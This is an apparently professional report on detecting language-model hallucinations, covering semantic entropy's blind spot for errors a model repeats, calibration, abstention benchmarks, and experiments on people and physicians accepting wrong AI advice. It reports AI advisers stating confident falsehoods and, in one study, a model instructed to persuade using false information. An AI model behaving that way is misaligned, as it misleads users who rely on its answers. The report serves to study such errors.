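Both token probabilities and simple comparisons of repeated answers have trouble with paraphrase. "The email ended the contract" and "The contract ended when the supplier sent the email" are different strings with the same meaning, and a model that splits its probability between them looks unsure when only the phrasing is open. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by measuring disagreement about meaning, in three steps:

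1. The software samples several answers to the same question. Their main experiments use ten.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model judges.
3. It computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

The standard version calculates p(c) from the model's token probabilities. A "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it performs about as well.

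Suppose a lawyer asks how many days' notice a standard form of contract requires. Of ten answers, five are 30 days, three are 60 and two are 90. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

Ten different answers would give the maximum H of ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten agree, they form one group with p = 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0.

Now suppose the lawyer asks whether the court accepted the email, and the model wrongly answers all ten times that it did. The entropy is again 0, the lowest possible score, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the answers are true. Semantic entropy therefore misses every error that the model repeats each time. Changing the threshold can't fix this, since a threshold low enough to flag H = 0 would flag every answer.

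Repeated sampling can miss an error even when the model sometimes answers correctly. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, the probability that ten samples will all be wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Having few possible answers also limits H. The answers to a yes-or-no question form at most two groups, so H cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. A firm that set its threshold at 0.8 would catch the confused answers about notice periods but could never flag the email answer, even if the samples split evenly.

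How well the method detects each of the four kinds of confident error depends on whether the error varies between samples. Invented citations are probably the easiest to detect, because a model that makes up a case name may well make up a different one next time. The method detects an omission only if some samples include the missing condition, since "email is enough" does not entail "email is enough if you also send a copy". If the model has never seen the client's contract, it will probably apply the general rule every time.

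Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models. The tasks covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics, and the six models were open, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a simple probe. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, as they usually would in a law firm. None of the tasks was legal. The researchers also withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes with them, so the results concern recall from memory.

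The grouping step can also cause false alarms. When one model was asked for the launch date of a television service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The software put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. This would happen often with legal answers, because one sample may cite a clause number that another leaves out.

Longer answers need an extra stage. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim would be an answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the software averaged the entropies across the questions. The method again performed better than the alternatives, except that P(True) did slightly better once more than about a fifth of the claims had been set aside. Checking a page of legal advice this way would take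 dozens of extra model calls.

### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They state that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad." Semantic entropy did better than probes that can in theory detect other kinds of error too, and they take this as evidence that confabulations were a principal kind of error in the models they tested.

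Variation between a model's answers may reveal a smaller share of its errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original wrong answer. They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

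Checks that rely on agreement between a model's answers can miss a larger share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers, 50 of them self-consistent, and a larger model makes 100, again with 50 self-consistent. Semantic entropy can't detect the self-consistent errors, which make up 25% of the small model's errors and 50% of the larger one's. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore be too high for a newer one.

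Tan and colleagues then tested the main signals on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. The ranges of AUROC were:

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
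| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy collapses on self-consistent errors almost entirely because of how those errors are defined. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, so its entropy is close to zero, and right answers can hardly score lower. The other rows are more informative, because token probabilities and P(True) could have detected doubt behind a repeated answer. They did so only weakly. Probes did better, which suggests that the activations contain some information that doesn't appear in the answers.

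The largest gain came from a probe that reads a second model's activations as it processes the first model's answer. This approach relies on the observation that different models seldom share the same consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A firm without access to activations might get part of this benefit by asking another developer's model the same question and comparing the answers. However, the 9.6% comes from trivia or science questions, and two models that learned about a minor ruling from the same mistaken article could make the same error far more often.

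*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers from small open models with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Over 68% of one group of confident errors by post-trained models persisted across ten new samples. Agreement among samples was barely better than chance at separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. The spread of the remaining probability over other tokens did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. This spread therefore holds some information, but a check that ranks a right answer above a wrong one only about seven times in ten would raise many false alarms.

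Models make some of these errors despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, so more training text or better documents would not cure all of them. *HACK* (2025) finds that when the tested models had that knowledge, between 9% and 43% of their hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that the same high-certainty errors recur across settings and that existing remedies have little effect on them.

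### Calibration and the cost of caution

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration makes a confidence threshold usable because it lets a firm predict how many errors will remain among the answers above the threshold.

Here is an invented tool that is perfectly calibrated. As before, it answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong.

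| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If the firm lets the tool answer only when its confidence is at least 70%, it gives 900 answers, of which 60 are wrong. At a threshold of 85%, it gives 800 answers, of which 35 are wrong. At 95%, only 5 of its answers are wrong, but it declines half of all questions, including 405 that it would have answered correctly. The strictest threshold therefore has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 45%.

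The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, the threshold should be 95% if a wrong answer on contract notice does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. Lawyers would then do half of the work by hand, but that might still be better than using a lower threshold.

Suppose that 40 of the 495 answers counted as right in the top row are errors that the model repeats with full confidence. Even the strictest threshold then lets through 45 wrong answers in 500, or 9% instead of the expected 1%.

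Calibration alone is also not enough. A tool that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Average calibration can also hide overconfidence in one field. If the tool reports 90% throughout but is right on 98% of everyday questions and 82% of legal ones, with equal numbers of each, it looks calibrated overall but is badly overconfident in law, so a firm has to check calibration on its own kind of question.

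### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%, so the benchmark still rewards many answers that a lawyer would consider guesses.

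When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the progress.

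The net score hides large differences in caution. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left only about 10% without a full answer. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, Fable therefore gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Opus 5.5 was not among the top three for accuracy, so at its strongest setting it was right on at most 66% of the questions and wrong on at most about 18%.

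Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, Fable's score falls from 46 to about 2 and Carbon's from 54 to about 44, assuming that neither model would change its behaviour if its instructions mentioned the higher penalty. Accuracy alone can mislead here, as it did on SimpleQA. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in another edition of the results, 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But their net scores imply that GPT-5.5 got about 37% of the questions wrong and Gemini about 22%.

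Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Fable was wrong on only 22% of the questions, but its rate is about 22/32, or 69%, which means that when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the October edition, 4%, but it is absent from the top three net scores, which implies that it got no more than about 48% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate in an earlier edition was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model unsuited to advising on contracts. It presumably declined almost everything it could not answer.

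These figures don't carry over directly to a law firm's tool. The questions test recall of facts, while much professional work involves reading documents and applying rules to a case. The overall score also averages over six domains, and in the 2025 tests the leading models in those domains came from three different developers. The score accounts for whether a model answered but not for how confident it sounded, so a model could improve its score by declining more often and still state its remaining errors with complete confidence.

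Developers' own reports are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI counts the answers that contain any error and those that repeat the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

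Two features of this test limit what a professional can learn from it. It uses conversations in which earlier models failed, so a new model that made just as many errors, but on different questions, would look better than those models. More importantly, users can report only the errors they noticed, so a reversed holding that a lawyer believed and sent to a client would never enter the test.

Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring abstention. It gives the model a task that would normally require a web search and checks whether the model reports that its search tool isn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra. But a broken tool is an obvious reason for doubt, and a model that reports one may still give no sign that it has misremembered a judgment.

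### Showing uncertainty to users

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that software could use an uncertainty score to decide when to decline to answer, fetch supporting documents, or warn the user. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" in clinical work and treats answers with low entropy as more trustworthy. Those answers are more trustworthy on average, but a doctor who sees "low uncertainty" beside an answer cannot tell from that label whether it is right or is an error the model would repeat every time.

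An experiment like Farquhar and colleagues', which measures only how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, cannot show whether displaying the score helps readers. That depends on what readers do with the answers that carry no warning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and that 60 of the wrong answers vary when the same question is sampled repeatedly while 40 do not. If the score flags 48 of those 60, none of the 40, and 90 right answers, then 862 answers carry no warning and 52 of them are wrong.

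Suppose also that lawyers who see no scores check everything and find half of the errors, so that 50 get through. If they see the scores, correct every flagged error and check the rest as before, only 26 get through. If they correct every flagged error but stop checking the rest, 52 get through, which is slightly worse than having no scores. A useful trial would therefore compare how often lawyers accept unflagged wrong answers with and without the scores. Showing that they accept fewer flagged errors would not be enough to establish that the scores help, because they might have become more careless about everything else.

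## How often people accept wrong answers in experiments

In that example, the number of lawyers who miss an unflagged error was an assumption. Psychologists have begun to measure how often people miss such errors by giving them an AI assistant and secretly making some of its answers wrong.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong and a right answer that takes some thought. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. The experiments used reworded puzzles, since many people know the originals.

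Participants with access to the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer on the others. About half of its answers were wrong, but all of them sounded confident and came with a short explanation.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no assistant.

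| | No assistant | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they asked for and 7.3% of the right ones, so they could tell them apart a little. But access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

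In Study 2, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% for those without a time limit, which is not a reliable difference. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, however, time pressure did appear to increase surrender to wrong advice. These results are consistent because the pooled model compared following wrong advice with rejecting it and then finding the right answer. Under time pressure, people who consulted a wrong assistant rejected its advice and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than without a time limit. They rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points more often. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore notice that an answer is wrong but replace it with another wrong answer.

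In Study 3, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Wrong advice still lowered the paid group's accuracy, from 64.2% of puzzles solved unaided to 45.5% when the assistant was wrong. Payment and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

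### Three acceptance rates from one experiment

The 79.8% in Study 1 covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant. They did so on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready, so the share of all such puzzles that ended with someone adopting the wrong answer was

0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.42

or about 42%. In most of the other cases, nobody had seen the wrong answer.

Even 42% overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answer was always the obvious one and many people would have made the same mistake alone. Someone who thought of 10 cents, opened the chat and read "10 cents" counts as having followed the assistant. Accuracy on wrong-advice puzzles was 14.3 points lower than in the group without an assistant, so in roughly one adoption in three the person would otherwise have answered correctly. The same experiment therefore supports "80% accepted wrong answers",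 "42% accepted wrong answers" and "wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points".

Some news reports quoted an acceptance rate without its denominator. Constantin (2026) reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Orland (2026) gives a rate of 73.2% "across 1,372 participants and over 9,500 individual trials" in the Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

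The 73.2% and the 79.8% are both shares of the trials in which people opened the chat and got wrong advice, but the 73.2% pools all three studies and a small online sample that repeated Study 1. It is lower mainly because the other studies had lower rates, particularly the paid group in Study 3, at 57.9%. People rejected the wrong advice and answered correctly in 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%. The 73.2% is based on roughly 2,000 of the 9,593 trials, because in the rest there was no assistant, the advice was right or the participant didn't open the chat.

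Which figures a law firm needs depends on how its lawyers use the tool. If they consult it when they like, the firm needs both the consultation rate and the acceptance rate. If the tool drafts every answer and a lawyer must approve it, every error is put in front of a lawyer, so the acceptance rate among people who consulted the assistant is closer to what the firm needs. But those people chose to consult it, and Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI did so more often. Lawyers who have no choice might be more sceptical than they were.

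### When an unreliable assistant still helps

Wrong advice lowers accuracy and right advice raises it, so the average effect depends on how often the assistant is right. If r is the share of puzzles with right advice, the accuracies in Study 1 give

average accuracy = 71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

This equals the unaided 45.8% when

r = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36

Access to the assistant therefore helps on average if its advice is right on more than about 36% of puzzles. An assistant that was right half the time would raise accuracy from 46% to about 51%, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 67%.

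The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow a more reliable assistant exactly as often as they did this one. If they instead copied every answer, their accuracy would equal the assistant's accuracy, r, and the break-even point would be their unaided accuracy of 45.8%. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would also be right 90% of the time, far above 67%. Wharton Executive Education (2026) similarly argues that deferring to AI can be rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. However, a person who copies everything catches none of the assistant's remaining errors.

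The break-even point also tends to rise with the user's skill. In Study 3 it was about 31% for the unpaid group and 53% for the paid group, which solved more puzzles unaided. Both figures are rough because each participant had only one puzzle without the assistant. A hypothetical specialist who is right on 95% of questions alone, 98% with right advice and 80% with wrong advice would have a break-even point of 15/18, or about 83%, so an assistant that helps a trainee could make this specialist less accurate.

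An average also gives every error the same weight, however harmful it is. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people in Study 1 would do much better overall but worse on the 10% of puzzles it got wrong. If a client stands to lose most on the questions the assistant gets wrong, the gain on the others may not make up for the harm.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A lawyer who is unsure about email notice can decline to answer and look it up. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people withheld an answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

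Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that online text seldom describes, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. They wanted to rule out the possibility that people followed the model because its advice was good. In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used answers it had given earlier. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

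Studies 2 to 4 added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, people saw a reminder of this rule at every question. Study 4 was the same except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. The shares of wrong answers in the table are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
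|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 3, advice on request** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 41% |
| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| **Study 4, advice shown unasked** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no stakes | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, stakes | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, stakes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

In the unpaid groups of Study 3, AI access raised the share of wrong answers by about 47 percentage points. The share of declined answers fell by 30 points and the share of right answers by 17, so more of the new errors replaced an "I don't know" than a right answer. Fewer admissions of ignorance could be a serious problem in a law firm, because such an admission often leads a lawyer to check the contract or go to the library.

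Participants probably copied most of the answers they saw. Two of the 18 prepared answers appear to match ones that Marcoccia and colleagues list as acceptable (a green turtle and a mainly white uniform), so someone who copied everything would have scored about 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%. Participants also asked for advice far more readily than the puzzle-solvers did, presumably because people feel able to work out a puzzle but can't work out the colour of a uniform they don't remember. In Study 2, unpaid participants consulted the AI on 5.4 of the six questions, or about 91%.

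Study 2 was the only one to measure confidence. Among people without stakes, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, about two and a half times as high. (The abstract's "nearly doubled" fits the group with stakes, where it was 38 and 74.)

This confidence helps to explain why the stakes did so little to make participants say "I don't know" again. The payments follow the same rule as the AA-Omniscience benchmark, under which answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who feels 74% sure should answer. Participants badly misjudged their chances, but their choice to answer was consistent with their estimates. A 40-cent penalty would raise the threshold to 80% and might change that choice.

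Stakes did make people more careful about the AI's advice. Participants with stakes asked for it less often (4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and gave more right answers when they had access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

Some press reports combine figures from different experiments among these. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports a fall in declined answers from 44% to 3% alongside a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%. The first result comes from Study 1b alone, and the second from the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4, where people without AI declined to answer less often than in Study 1b.

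### Whether a good record makes errors more persuasive

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people treat an assistant that has proved reliable, which neither earlier set of experiments did. Working alone, participants answered hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

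In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students each had five conversations with the adviser. In the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer. If the adviser had always been right before, 95% of students switched to its answer, compared with 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. These rates are high partly because students had been very unsure of their original answer to the final question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

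The adviser with the perfect record argued for a wrong answer to 24 of the students and succeeded in 96% of its attempts. The adviser with the mixed record did the same with 21 students and succeeded in 71%. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that people may accept a reliable tool's rare errors most readily. If so, the acceptance rate would rise with the tool's accuracy, which would undermine the assumption behind the 36% break-even point.

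People adjusted to the adviser's record only when they learned the correct answers. With this feedback, the main persuasion rates across the four experiments were 67% for a helpful adviser and 21% for an unhelpful one. Participants without feedback had only the adviser's arguments to judge by, and a consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one.

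These rates use yet another denominator, because everyone had to talk to the adviser and counted as persuaded only if they gave up an answer they had already chosen. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, a person could "follow" an assistant that merely agreed with them. Jones and colleagues also told their model to persuade people and allowed it to use false information. A tool without those instructions may defend a wrong answer less when a lawyer questions it, so their figures could be too high for ordinary errors. They also found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer did.

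### How far the figures apply to professional work

The assistants in these experiments were wrong far more often than any tool a firm would knowingly keep. Shaw and Nave's participants met wrong advice on about half of the puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants on nearly all questions. Capraro and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right, and IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* notes that their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. A lawyer whose tool is wrong on an average of one answer in 50 could become less watchful than someone who has just seen three wrong answers in seven puzzles, but deferring to the tool could also be more reasonable. An experiment with so few errors would have to be very large to measure how often people accept them.

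The tasks also left out opening the source, the check that matters most in legal work. Many participants accepted answers like "10 cents" even though they could have tested them with simple arithmetic, but nobody can recall the colour of a uniform by thinking harder. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere. The email answer falls between these cases because the lawyer can find the error, but only by taking the time to read the judgment. The experiments measure whether people think about an answer, but provide little evidence of whether they would look it up.

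The participants were students and members of the public, with at most 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery at stake on each answer. Professionals know more and have much more to lose, but only experiments with professionals can show how far that lowers the acceptance rate. Judging by the paid groups, higher stakes would probably help. But the largest improvement, the doubling of rejections in Study 3, came when participants were told immediately about every mistake. A lawyer who wrongly advises that an email ended a contract may learn of the mistake only months later, when the other side sends a letter, or may never learn of it.

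## Whether experts catch wrong answers in their own field

A contract lawyer who already knows the judgment on email notice will see at once that the model has reversed it. Participants in the puzzle and film experiments had little such knowledge, so professionals might accept far fewer wrong answers than they did. Medicine is a good field for testing this because researchers can write cases with an agreed diagnosis and score physicians' answers against it.

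### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference material. Half got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

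Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning in each answer. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

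These averages understate what a wrong recommendation does, because three of the six cases in the second group still came with a good one. If that group did as well as the other on the unaltered cases, its first-choice accuracy on the altered ones was

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7%

or about 29 points lower. Some physicians never saw the errors at all. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, accuracy among those who did consult it fell by about 41 points.

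Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 29 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the right advice that the other group had. The figures don't separate physicians who would have misdiagnosed the patient alone from those who gave up a correct diagnosis because of ChatGPT's advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, only that a large effect remained after 20 hours of it. But it fills a gap in the puzzle experiments, because these physicians could look things up and had about 12 minutes for each case.

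A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so physicians can apparently use a warning about a particular answer. The higher average does not show whether they also became less careful about wrong recommendations that happened to get a good rating.

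### Errors that the model made itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a dermatology retrieval tool that answers from guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, all worked in dermatology, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

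Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions that CORA got right from those it got wrong:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

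When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 17 of 48 cases (35%), and those who had started with a wrong answer stayed wrong in all 44 cases. Their review therefore failed to correct the tool's error in two-thirds of cases. The share in which they accepted CORA's answer may be lower, because in some of the 44 cases they may have kept a different wrong answer.

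Without help, physicians were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right but on only 52% of those it got wrong (first row of the table), so the tool tended to fail on questions that the experts were also more likely to get wrong. A firm that tests its lawyers on ordinary questions will probably overestimate how well they do on the ones the model gets wrong.

CORA still improved accuracy on average. Right advice raised accuracy by about 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 18. By the same calculation as for the puzzles, the tool therefore helps on average if it is right more than about 53% of the time, well above the 36% for Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants. CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question, since every physician answered alone first and no group reconsidered without CORA.

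Physicians more often gave up a right answer when they thought a cited passage supported CORA's wrong one. There were 48 cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong. In 25 of them, the physician judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and kept the right answer in 23 of those 25. In the other 23 cases, the physician thought at least one passage did support it, and kept the right answer in only 8.

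This study bears directly on the reversed holding. The puzzle experiments left out the step of opening the source, but here physicians had the source on the screen, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to say whether it supported the answer. Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble telling a passage on the right disease or drug from one that establishes the answer. A judgment about notice by email that sets out the supplier's argument at length would be just as easy to misread.

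The numbers are small, and the 35% who kept their answer despite a citation that seemed to support CORA's could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to find support for CORA's, in which case their doubt, rather than the citation, explains the change of mind. Trusting a supportive citation was also reasonable on the whole. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supportive passage, compared with 65.8% where they found none.

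### How much experience protects

The largest drops in accuracy come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

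| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, only the most experienced readers did much better than the others, and even their accuracy fell by 37 points. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally. A firm that judged its reviewers only on cases where the suggestion was right could not tell which of them would catch an error.

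*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They report an automation bias rate of only about 7%, and cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%.

Much of the difference comes from what the studies measure. Rosbach and colleagues count "negative consultations", in which an expert makes a correct judgement alone and then abandons it because of wrong advice. This is a stricter test than Dratsch's because it leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway. The percentage also depends heavily on the denominator, which the abstract of Rosbach and colleagues' study doesn't give. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the same 17 reversals are 2% of all 736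 decisions, 18% of the 92 in which CORA was wrong, and 35% of the 48 in which a reversal was possible. A rate of 7% over all decisions would be compatible with experts quite often abandoning correct judgements when the advice was wrong.

The pathologists' AI produced a number from an image and wrote no prose, so the study is only indirect evidence about language models. Still, its detailed findings are consistent with the rest of the evidence. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. The AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Under time pressure, reversals were no more frequent, but the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors.

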